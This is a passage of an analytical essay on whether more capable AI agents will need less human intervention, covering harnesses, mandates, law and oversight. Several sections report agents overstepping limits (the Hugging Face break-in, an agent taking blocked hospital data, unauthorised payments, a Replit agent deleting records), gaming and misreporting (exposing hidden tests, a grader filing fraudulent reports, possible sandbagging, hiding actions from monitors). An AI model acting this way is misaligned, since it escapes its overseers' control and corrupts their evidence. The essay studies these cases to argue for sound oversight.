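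In smaller projects, agents already do much of the routine approving. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) describes a night when Claude Code agents built 11 features of his iPhone app, one after another, in 14.6 hours. One session acted as manager, and for each feature it approved another agent's plan, had a fresh Claude Opus agent and OpenAI's Codex review the code, and merged the result. In a more ordinary set-up, a person would have made most of those decisions. However, the 11 features were those that passed the agents' own checks, so we can't tell from that count how many the app's users would have accepted.

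Automatic review can also work at a scale that people could not match. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. Software checked every action before it took effect, more than a billion that month, and blocked about one in 47,000. Checking each action for five seconds would have taken about 8,700 people working full time. A second system reviews finished work and marks roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automatic checks, and people see about 50 of them. A company can therefore greatly reduce the number of decisions it puts in front of people, though these figures don't measure how many harmful actions both systems missed.

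In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests progress could be even faster. He writes that a simple extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away, and he sees no clear bottlenecks. If he is right, agents would soon do some of the hardest research without human intervention. He acknowledges that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear.

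Mowshowitz was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the eleven-week investigation behind the estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports the finding that human researchers remain in control and that most of the acceleration comes from using AI as an assistant. METR saw only "some signs" that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. Outsiders can't check how strong those signs are, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

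Faster progress on benchmarks makes a large reduction in interventions more likely, but it doesn't show how many each improvement removes. A company could double the pace of its research while its researchers intervened as often as before.

### Harder tasks, rare failures and missing tests

People give agents harder work as the agents improve, so the amount of human help may not decline much. OpenAI writes that agents still need significant human steering, especially as tasks become more complex. It also expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. In Anthropic's data, Claude asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

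This is a good reason to doubt that people will have less to do, but it does little to refute the claim that better models remove interventions, because an agent that moves from easy tasks to hard ones may need far less help than before with any given task. The two sides often disagree only because one is counting total interventions and the other is counting interventions on a fixed task.

Rare failures are harder to eliminate. Suppose there are 1,000 different situations that an agent can't handle, and each turns up in one run out of 10,000. About 9.5% of runs will contain at least one of them. If developers find and fix 100 of these situations, the share only falls to 8.6%. Finding them is also slow, since it takes about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing any particular one. If failures follow this pattern, interventions will fall quickly while developers fix the common failures,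 then hardly fall at all.

Defenders of the fast view can reply that nobody has to fix such failures one by one, because a model that gets better at navigating unfamiliar software will handle many situations its developers never saw. The AI Village supports this, since viewers used to rescue agents from many kinds of trouble on many websites, and staff didn't write a separate fix for each. The argument works best when rare failures share a cause, and less well when each depends on some local peculiarity, such as a client who has to receive invoices on paper.

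Companies may also keep people involved after agents could do without them, because it can be cheaper. If a reply takes five dollars' worth of an employee's time and the agent would need twenty dollars' worth of extra attempts to get the same result, asking the employee is cheaper. And once a company has to keep an employee on call for one kind of problem, it saves little by removing the need for help with others, since it pays that person either way. So some of the interventions in next year's logs will be there because removing them wouldn't have saved enough money.

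Much work also has no easy test. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent activity in Anthropic's February 2026 study, and Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run it and see whether it works. In law, medicine or finance, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it. Falling intervention rates among programmers are therefore only weak evidence that lawyers will intervene less.

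Research has the same difficulty. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Evidently, the ability to run experiments and write code was no longer what limited these agents.

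Two cases can't establish a rate, and researchers who have already answered a question may expect other answers to follow their own approach. The rejections also don't show that a few interventions would have saved the work. Still, a model that passes every software test can fail here, and nobody has a test suite for whether a finding is worth publishing. Models may learn this kind of judgement from examples, as they learned to code, which would support the fast view. But training needs a signal of success, and expert opinions are much slower and more expensive to collect than test results.

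In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, though development could accelerate further. He says many of METR's conclusions match his own. Since Anthropic sells these models, he has little commercial reason to understate what they can do.

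### Does a better harness remove the work or move it?

Writing a rule into a harness once saves people from repeating the same intervention in many runs. The AI Village gives its Gemini agents two extra instructions because those agents kept making the same mistakes. The agents must use a particular tool to locate a button before clicking it, and must never use more than one tool at a time. Viewers or staff could have typed these reminders again and again, but the instructions take no more of anyone's time once written, however long the agents run.

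In the terms of *MatHarness*, the work has moved from $H_{\rm run}$ to $H_{\rm cap}$, and has become much smaller on the way. It doesn't always shrink. If a rule takes $m$ minutes to write and test, and prevents an interruption of $v$ minutes in a share $f$ of runs, it saves time only after

$$n = \frac{m}{fv}$$

runs. A rule that takes half an hour to write and prevents a five-minute interruption in every tenth run pays for itself after 60 runs. If the interruption occurs in one run out of a thousand, the rule needs 6,000 runs. Tools written by people are therefore good at removing frequent interventions and bad at removing rare ones, unless the rare ones prevent serious harm.

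With a harness built for one kind of work, people can do much of their thinking before the run. Binksmith gives the example of programmers who built harnesses to help models play Pokémon, with tools for navigating the game and understanding what was happening. Models play far better with these tools, but it becomes difficult to tell how much of the problem the programmer has solved. Someone who counted only the interventions made after the game began would conclude that the agent needed no human help. That is true of Pokémon with that harness, but it can't be assumed for a game without one.

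Agents can now write parts of the harness. Claude wrote the guide for translating Bun's code and edited the standing instructions to add Sumner's ban. But Sumner noticed the problem and decided what the rule should be, and both were bigger parts of the job than typing it. To remove the human work altogether, an agent would also have to notice that something was going wrong and check whether the new rule helped.

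Noticing problems in an agent's run is becoming easier to automate. Blahunka gave an agent all the transcripts from his overnight run and had it assign every second to a category, such as building, testing or waiting for a message. This would have taken a person days, though the agent estimated that it had miscategorized about 10% of the time. It found that the model itself had been working for only 26% of the time. After a few changes, the next run produced twice as many features, but the comparison is rough because the features were different.

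A fully automatic version would let an agent read its logs, propose a change to the harness, test it on a set of tasks and keep it if the results improved. There is no obvious obstacle to this when software can measure the result, such as features per night or tests passed. In those cases, agents could take over most of $H_{\rm cap}$ as well as $H_{\rm run}$, and the objection that tools only move human work earlier would be much weaker. The payback formula would also change, because a rule that takes a few cents of computing to write, instead of half an hour of an engineer's time, is worth writing for much rarer problems.

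If agents write the harness, people would still have to do two kinds of preparation. The owner would have to supply facts about what they want, and people would have to maintain the permissions and the final tests. A company should keep those where the agents can't change them, because an agent that can edit its own harness can also edit the checks on its work. GPT-5.6 Sol exposed hidden tests to get better scores in METR's evaluation, and an agent that does the same kind of thing might improve its record by weakening a reviewer. Maintaining the permissions and final tests is less work than maintaining the whole harness, but more important to get right.

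To test whether agent-written tools save human effort, an evaluator can have people write one harness for a new kind of task and agents write another, then run both on tasks that neither group had seen. The evaluator should count all the hours people spend, before and during the runs. If the agents' harness succeeds as often and takes a tenth of the human time, it has removed most of the work. If people instead spend the saved hours correcting the harness, their work has shifted from writing it to fixing it.

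### What Anthropic and OpenAI mean by human direction

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing a measure of how much of its own research Claude does. The R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. In Mint's account of the levels, AL0 means no AI involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. At AL5, it handles everything from identifying a problem to deploying the solution, with no human in the loop.

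In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. A supervisor may still intervene in an AL4 task by correcting the agent or answering its questions, so the 26% doesn't measure how much work Claude does reliably alone. Only the share at AL5 would measure that, but a task could fall short of AL5 just because a person approved the final step.

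*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records of July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then researched how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Written records probably understate how often people make quick corrections in conversation, and a Claude model may overstate Claude's part in the work.

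A scale with a few broad levels can also make steady progress look sudden. If many tasks were just below the threshold between "collaborates" and "leads" in February, a modest improvement would have moved them across it by August. The rise from 1% to 26% is too large to dismiss, but projecting it forward in a straight line would be a mistake. Moving from AL4 to AL5 requires people to stop supervising, which depends on what Anthropic allows as well as on what Claude can do.

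Rai reports that, according to Anthropic's stock market filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing its work. Engineers could still be intervening often, since Claude could write most of the code while a person makes every important choice.

OpenAI has set itself goals in similar terms. It says it has reached the first, an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028 it aims to have an automated AI researcher that works "under human supervision". Kahn says this system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input, but OpenAI's wording doesn't specify who chooses the questions.

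Both goals leave room for people to intervene. Human employees are supervised too, and how often they need to talk to a manager varies. Reaching OpenAI's 2028 goal on time would therefore not show how often its automated researcher needs help. People at OpenAI currently set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to train larger models or release them. High-level planning makes up very little of the text that its coding agents produce, though this may be partly because a plan is much shorter than the program that carries it out.

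In an essay that Kahn quotes, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that the main challenge is to automate research in a way that "keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". He also expects progress to depend increasingly on how confident developers are in their monitoring. If developers act on these views, they could choose to keep intervening often in AI research, even after their agents can work without intervention.

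### Making a forecast for one agent

A company that wants to know how the next model will affect its own agent can learn more by testing the agent on a fixed set of tasks than from any of these figures. It should choose tasks that resemble its real work, keep them private so that developers can't train on them, and rerun them whenever the model or the harness changes. The same people should supervise each time, under the same rules about when to step in, and the company should record the success rate alongside the number of interventions.

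Changing the model and the harness separately shows which of them helped. Suppose the company finds these numbers of interventions per 100 tasks:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 26 |
| New model | 22 | 18 |

The new model alone removes 18 interventions and the new harness alone removes 14, but together they remove 22 instead of 32 because 10 of the interventions appear in both counts. This overlap is likely wherever a harness supplies reminders that a better model wouldn't need. A company that expects a much better model within months may therefore decide not to build a reminder system now, and instead connect the agent to records whose contents no model could guess.

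The company should also break the counts down by kind before projecting them. If 20 of the original 40 interventions were reminders and all of those have gone, the remaining 18 won't necessarily disappear at the same rate. They may include questions the agent could answer with another year of progress, but also decisions the owner would want to make however good the agent became.

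## Finding the interventions that capability would not remove

To find the interventions that better models would not remove, an evaluator can go through each intervention in the log and imagine that the agent knew everything it could look up or infer and never made a mistake in its reasoning. If the run would still fail or do unacceptable harm without the intervention, then the intervention bears on reliability. It bears on legitimacy if someone with standing in the matter would object to the same result because no person had approved it.

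More capable models would not need most reminders. People may still need to give an agent authority, choose what its work is for, or restrain it when its aims differ from theirs or it judges its limits differently than they do.

### Permission that depends on who gives it

A more accurate agent would need certain permissions just as much as a less accurate one. A clinic's agent may be almost certain that a patient would let it send her records to a specialist, but the clinic doesn't have her consent until she agrees. Similarly, a contract needs the signature of someone entitled to sign it, and an agent may use a bank login only if the account holder allows it. The AI Village's rule about contacting strangers is different, because the staff introduced it in response to the agents' bad judgment.

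The law sometimes requires human involvement. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to monitor the system, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, stop it safely, and stay aware of automation bias.

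Most of this is oversight rather than intervention, so a system that nobody ever had to stop could comply. Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, which recognises people from a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule can improve reliability by catching false matches, but it would still apply to a system that never made one. EU or national law can waive it for the police and border control if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

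These duties will not apply until 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Lawmakers postponed them in an amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

Businesses can also refuse to deal with an agent, even when its user has authorised it to act. Meta's personal agent, Muse, can phone US businesses to book a haircut or ask for a quote. *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters report published by The Business Times in September 2026, draws on internal company posts. One employee wrote that his insurance company kept hanging up when it heard that the caller was an AI. To get around such problems, Meta let half of its employees use Muse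 with human contractors to whom it could pass calls.

The contractors had no more authority from the policyholder than Muse did, so the insurer presumably objected to talking to a machine. It would have refused a more capable Muse too, unless Muse hid that it was a machine. Such refusals make an agent less reliable because the user doesn't get the result.

It is harder to say how often refusals are the problem. A Meta vice-president wrote that human callers succeeded 95 to 98% of the time in some tests and that the AI succeeded less often, but didn't give the AI's rate. Some of the AI's failures could have been ordinary misunderstandings, which a better model might avoid. According to 2019 figures in Shivam's *Why human oversight remains crucial as AI agents become more autonomous*, a person started about a quarter of the calls made by Google's Duplex, an earlier system that phoned restaurants,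 and had to help with 15% of the rest. People were involved in about 36% of calls overall, but these figures also don't show how many of those calls a more capable system could have handled alone.

Meta soon withdrew the human callers. Employees had complained that private information could reach contractors, and the vice-president admitted that Meta should have disclosed the arrangement before testing it. Using contractors got around one refusal of consent, but Meta had not properly asked its own users for consent.

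### What a standing mandate leaves open

One objection is that people can give authority in advance. A patient can agree once to all future referrals, and a company can authorise an agent to sign small contracts. The log would then contain no intervention. Laws and customs can also change. The insurer could open a line for AI callers next year, and the legislators who postponed Article 14 could amend it.

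| What the person supplies | How someone could supply it before the run | What could still interrupt the run |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Agree in advance to a described class of actions | A case that the description doesn't clearly cover |
| Credentials | Give the agent its own login with set limits | A service that doesn't admit agents |
| A signature | Authorise the agent to sign within limits | A counterparty or a law that requires the person |
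| A legally required check | Only as far as the law allows | The check itself, until the law changes |

For any case that someone foresaw and described, the objection defeats the claim that the intervention is permanent. But greater capability doesn't give a model the mandate or change the law; it can only give people a better reason to do either.

An unforeseen case is harder. Suppose a manager authorises an agent to renew office contracts that cost up to €5,000 a month. A supplier offers a good price of €4,800 a month if the company commits for three years. The agent could accept without exceeding its monthly limit, but the company would owe €172,800 in total. The manager never thought about contract length, so her mandate doesn't settle whether she has authorised this one.

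She could have added a rule for cases she had not thought of. A rule to refuse them all would require no intervention, but the company would lose some good offers. A rule to ask her would keep the intervention. A rule that lets the agent do whatever it expects her to want would remove the intervention, but she would be accepting responsibility in advance for its wrong guesses. A more capable agent will make fewer wrong guesses, which makes the last rule more attractive. She still has to decide whether to adopt it, and the company's rules may not allow it for some contracts.

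An agent also has to recognise when a case is unforeseen. Ethan Mollick writes in the blog One Useful Thing that he asked two agents for help with a task, and one of them emailed a colleague of his. He had earlier given it permission to send email, and he blames himself for what happened. The permission covered the action, but he hadn't expected the agent to use it that way.

Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, attributes the problem to people and agents making decisions at different levels. A user authorises a task, the harness checks single operations, and the harm appears in the outcome. A person could approve 47 reasonable operations in a row without approving their combined result. Huang criticises Article 14 for requiring effective oversight without specifying which of these levels it must cover.

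Huang also takes a test from a Google DeepMind framework, under which people would delegate a task only if they could verify its outcome automatically. In Huang's view, a user who hands over a task whose outcome nobody can formally specify has granted a licence rather than delegated a task. This is too strict for delegation in general, since people authorise lawyers and estate agents without formally specifying the outcome. But a lawyer who abuses a broad mandate can lose the right to practise or have to pay damages. An AI agent can't bear those consequences, so a broad mandate leaves the agent's owner or developer answerable for choices that neither of them saw.

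Other people also have to recognise the mandate. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that US banks block outside AI agents from making transactions in customers' accounts. A customer therefore can't give such an agent the right to pay bills from their account. The banks give their own agents defined credentials and limits, much as they would an employee, and have to record what each agent did and whether a person approved it. They could eventually do the same for customers' agents, which would remove most of the interventions that exist because of the ban.

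### Deciding what is worth doing

Suppose a town council has an agent redesign its bus routes. The budget can cover either a late bus to the hospital or a daily bus to three villages. The agent can work out how many people would use each service and how long they would otherwise wait. It can't look up which group matters more, because the council hasn't decided.

The choice of goals affects reliability in an unusual way, because nobody has yet decided what result the agent should achieve. If the agent picks the hospital bus and runs it perfectly, it has neither succeeded nor failed until the council says what it wanted. The choice also affects legitimacy, since the villagers can reasonably expect their elected council to make it.

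People usually choose the goals before a run starts. Mollick describes a software operation at the company StrongDM where people decide what to build, agents write and test all the code, and no human reviews it. Agents can therefore work unaided for very long periods even when people must choose the goals, and that choice requires an intervention only when a conflict like the one between the two bus routes comes up during the run.

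The strongest objection is that an agent may predict such choices well. It could read the minutes of every council meeting, notice that the majority has favoured health services for ten years, and predict that the council will vote for the hospital bus. If it were right 95% of the time, asking the council would delay every decision and change one in twenty.

For many choices, this is a good argument. Someone who lets an agent pick a hotel wants a room they will like, and an agent that accurately predicts their preferences will pick one. Few people would feel wronged at not choosing it themselves. The same is true of many decisions in Konrad's and Sumner's projects, and more capable agents should take over a growing share of them.

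But being able to predict a decision doesn't entitle anyone to make it. A pollster who forecast every election correctly would have no right to appoint the government. Voters would object even if the pollster appointed the people they were about to elect, because they would have lost the power to choose differently. Villagers can also hold council members answerable for voting for the hospital bus, by questioning them about their reasons and voting them out. They can't do this if the agent decides based on its forecast, because no member has voted.

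Deliberation can also change what people want. Council members who hear from a villager without a car may vote differently than they have in the past. An agent might predict this change by simulating the meeting, but then the members themselves would not have heard the villager.

Long use of predictions would also make them harder to check. If the agent decided everything for five years, it would have no recent votes to learn from, only its own earlier choices and a town that had adapted to them. To find out whether the predictions were still accurate, the council would have to keep making some decisions itself, without seeing what the agent predicted. If 50 such decisions all matched the predictions, the council could be 95% confident that the true rate of disagreement was below about 6%. It would not know whether any remaining disagreements involved the decisions it cared about most.

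The entitlement to decide can also be delegated. The council could vote to let the agent settle all route conflicts below a certain cost, and residents might accept that. The question then becomes what the agent's mandate covers, with the same difficulty over unforeseen cases. The council still can't avoid choosing, because leaving the matter to the agent is also a choice, which the council can reverse.

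Mollick gives a separate reason for involving people in choosing projects. In research he worked on, AI systems produced more commercially viable ideas than groups of people did, but the ideas were very similar to one another. If a thousand companies used the same model to choose projects, they might all pursue similar ones. This reason probably won't last, since he reports that better prompting brought the variety of ideas close to human levels.

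### Agents that go beyond what people allowed

A more capable agent still needs people to decide what it may do and which goals it should pursue. Greater capability can increase that need when the agent's aims, or its sense of what it may do, differ from those of the people it works for.

AI companies disclosed many cases of agents exceeding their scope in 2026. The best known is the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 OpenAI agents took part in breaking into its systems while taking a test of their security skills. Mollick recounts that they were trying to learn how a grader would judge their answers, although no such grader existed. OpenAI had not set up any of the agents to ask a person for help.

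*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's public list contained 19 incidents by mid-October. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first blocked its request. In another, an agent paid for something with cryptocurrency that its testers had not given it. Both agents questioned in their written reasoning whether the action was ethical or permitted, then went ahead. They had apparently already considered the objection, so reminding them of it might not have stopped them.

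Some incidents did little or no visible harm. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that found public information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet, although nobody had asked them to. The Commission said that the agents accessed no nonpublic information. A test only for damage would have passed those runs. The objection to them is mainly about legitimacy, whereas the break-in at Hugging Face was also a failure of reliability because it did unacceptable harm.

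California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the safety of its testing. Inc. Russia reports that the complaint refers to at least 80 incidents, and Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* attributes that number to OpenAI's own internal investigation. OpenAI rejects the accusations and argues that the suit singles out one company for an industry-wide risk. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between July and September.

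These numbers can't give a failure rate, for the same reason the 695 incidents in the earlier study couldn't. Many of the agents were also experimental models being tested, sometimes without the safeguards that public versions have. But ordinary products have overstepped too. Huang describes an investor who wrote limits in capital letters for a coding agent from the company Replit. On the ninth day, the agent deleted 1,206 records about executives and told him, wrongly, that he couldn't get them back.

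The incidents are better evidence that agents misjudge or disregard their limits than that they have goals of their own. Most of the agents were still trying to complete their assigned task. According to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the agents in the Hugging Face attack were looking for information that would help them do well in an exam, as OpenAI had asked them to. The distinction hardly matters to the company whose systems they entered, but it affects the remedy. Clearer limits and training might correct an agent that misjudges its scope, but would be less effective against one that was hiding a different aim.

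### Why more capability can mean more need for protection

Russell asks how people can keep power over systems more powerful than themselves. A simple calculation shows how the problem can grow. Let $a$ be the chance that an agent attempts something beyond its permission during a run, $s$ the chance that the attempt succeeds, and $d$ the damage if it does. The expected damage per run is

$$D = a\,s\,d.$$

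Better alignment, meaning a closer match between what an agent does and what people want from it, lowers $a$. Greater capability tends to raise $s$, and $d$ as well if people give the agent more access. Suppose a new model attempts forbidden actions in 1% of runs instead of 2%, but succeeds at 60% of its attempts instead of 10%. It would do three times as much damage, even though it attempts forbidden actions half as often.

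OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, shows that $a$ need not fall either. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model went beyond its authorised scope without checking back, and in some cases did not accurately report what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had also become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing.

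Those changes may be connected. An agent that pushes through obstacles will finish more jobs, but some obstacles are there to keep it out. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between the two. So if a log of interventions shows an agent asking less often, the agent may have learned to act without permission it still needs.

One shelved model doesn't establish a trend. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the version the company did release is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. If both sets of tests are right, this ability improved with one model and got worse with the next. OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, but the unfavourable result deserves some extra weight because the company was willing to cancel a launch despite having a strong commercial reason to prefer a favourable result.

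### What would justify trusting a monitor

The main objection is that agents could be restrained without people. Better training could make agents keep to their limits, and AI monitors could watch for the times they don't. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than testers with approval fatigue did, so replacing human approval of each action with a good monitor would probably make people safer.

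The question is how anyone would know that the monitor is good. Let $v$ be the share of forbidden actions that the monitor can see, $c$ the share of those it recognises, and $g$ the share of its alarms that lead someone or something to stop the agent in time. The share of forbidden actions that the whole arrangement prevents is

$$v\,c\,g.$$

If the monitor sees 90% of forbidden actions and recognises 99% of those, but only half of its alarms come in time to stop the action, it prevents about 45% of all forbidden actions.

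Each of these had problems in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. An automatic grader marked some answers from the hospital-data incident as correct, although the agent had obtained the data without permission. OpenAI added four incidents to its list in October, three of which it had discovered only months after they happened.

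A monitor might also misreport what it finds. According to Forlini, on 6 October a model OpenAI uses as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation. If the monitor is the same kind of model as the agent, the company needs reasons to trust it other than the monitor's own account.

OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all relevant training and evaluation runs and cut models off from the live internet during them. It also had teams of agents try to escape, and fixed the weaknesses they found. In Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. That is useful evidence, but it does not rule out that an agent could do so with more effort. METR and Redwood had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the weaknesses they reported.

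The company can estimate $c$ by testing the monitor with planted violations. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than one violation in 1,000, it would have to catch about 3,000 in a row. But an agent looking for gaps doesn't choose its violations at random. If it finds a kind that the monitor misses, it can repeat it, and a high average catch rate is then no protection. The planted violations should therefore include the best attempts of capable agents instructed to get past the monitor.

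Even that test assumes that the agents try their hardest. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes OpenAI's admission that it would probably not notice if GPT-6 Astra secretly underperformed on purpose. An agent that did this could make the monitor look better than it is. OpenAI therefore treats the model's alignment as its main protection and the monitoring of its written reasoning as an additional layer. But a model such as Astra can behave better in tests while its reasoning becomes harder to monitor.

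A company would have good reason to trust its monitors if they had caught such attempts over many months, came from different developers than the agents, and worked from records that no agent could alter. Outsiders should be able to repeat the tests. OpenAI has begun giving several research organisations access to its internal systems. But one of them, Apollo Research, may study only the models and training periods agreed beforehand, and OpenAI can withhold material for security and commercial reasons.

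None of these conditions requires a person to watch each action, and other AI systems could one day do most of the testing. So these conditions don't establish that agents will always need human intervention either. But they do require evidence about the agents and monitors, and a more capable model doesn't come with that evidence. Some of the evidence also stops applying with each new model, which may be able to do what its predecessor failed to do in the tests. For now, people have to judge whether the evidence is good enough, and someone has to be able to shut the agents down when it isn't.

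A company can meanwhile reduce its dependence on monitors by lowering $s$ and $d$ directly. An agent that can't reach the payment system doesn't need someone to stop it from making payments, however poorly it understands its limits. The banks in Reuters' report are separating agents from critical systems, limiting how long they can work, and keeping passwords and activity records out of their reach. The AI Act's preamble, in the passage that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also calls for built-in constraints that a high-risk system can't override.

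### The case against fully autonomous agents

Some researchers think developers should not build agents that operate without any human control. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) places AI systems on a scale of five levels. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths. At the third, it decides how to use tools, and at the fourth, it controls when to continue and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code.

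They then examine how giving agents more control affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They find that greater autonomy increases both the benefits and the risks for efficiency, and increases the risks for privacy, safety and security. They worry most about the top level, where an agent writes its own code. Developers who control an agent's code can restrict what it does, for instance by blocking contact with third parties, but an agent that writes its own code could create breaches that its developers didn't foresee. They find many risks and "no clear benefit" at that level, so they recommend semi-autonomous systems.

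The incidents of 2026 fit this warning well, since many involved agents getting around restrictions that their developers had thought sufficient. The judgement about benefits now looks less convincing. On the five-level scale, any agent that writes and runs code is fully autonomous, including the one that translated Bun. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy more narrowly, as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". Sumner's agents had constraints, and he could stop them. The position is much easier to defend under the narrower definition, but it is no longer an argument against most of the coding agents that people use.

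StrongDM's operation is a harder case because no human reviews the code. If its tests are good, the company gets working software with less human effort, which is a clear benefit. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that the operation is also only semi-autonomous, because people still decide what to build and could switch the agents off. That seems right, but it means their recommendation may require very little human involvement.

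Mitchell and colleagues also mostly compare agents with one another and say less about the people who would control them, whose mistakes can outweigh their help once an agent is reliable enough. They do consider the argument that strong AI could counterbalance human error, and the hope that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work, could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. They reply that such a system can be useful without being fully autonomous, and that people should always keep some control. This reply is sound where human control has few drawbacks, but it would be less convincing if waiting for a person made the system act too late to help.

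They cite as a precedent a false alarm in which computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching North America. Bomber crews went to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The case strongly supports checking a catastrophic decision against an independent source. Software might have made the same comparison, but few people would have wanted it to make the final decision, even if it had a better record than the officers on duty.

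The paper's argument rests mostly on harm, and so on reliability, though its claim that people should always keep some control also appeals to legitimacy. That requirement would be fully met if a person could stop an agent but never had reason to. The argument therefore supports permanent oversight, even of an agent that needs no interventions.
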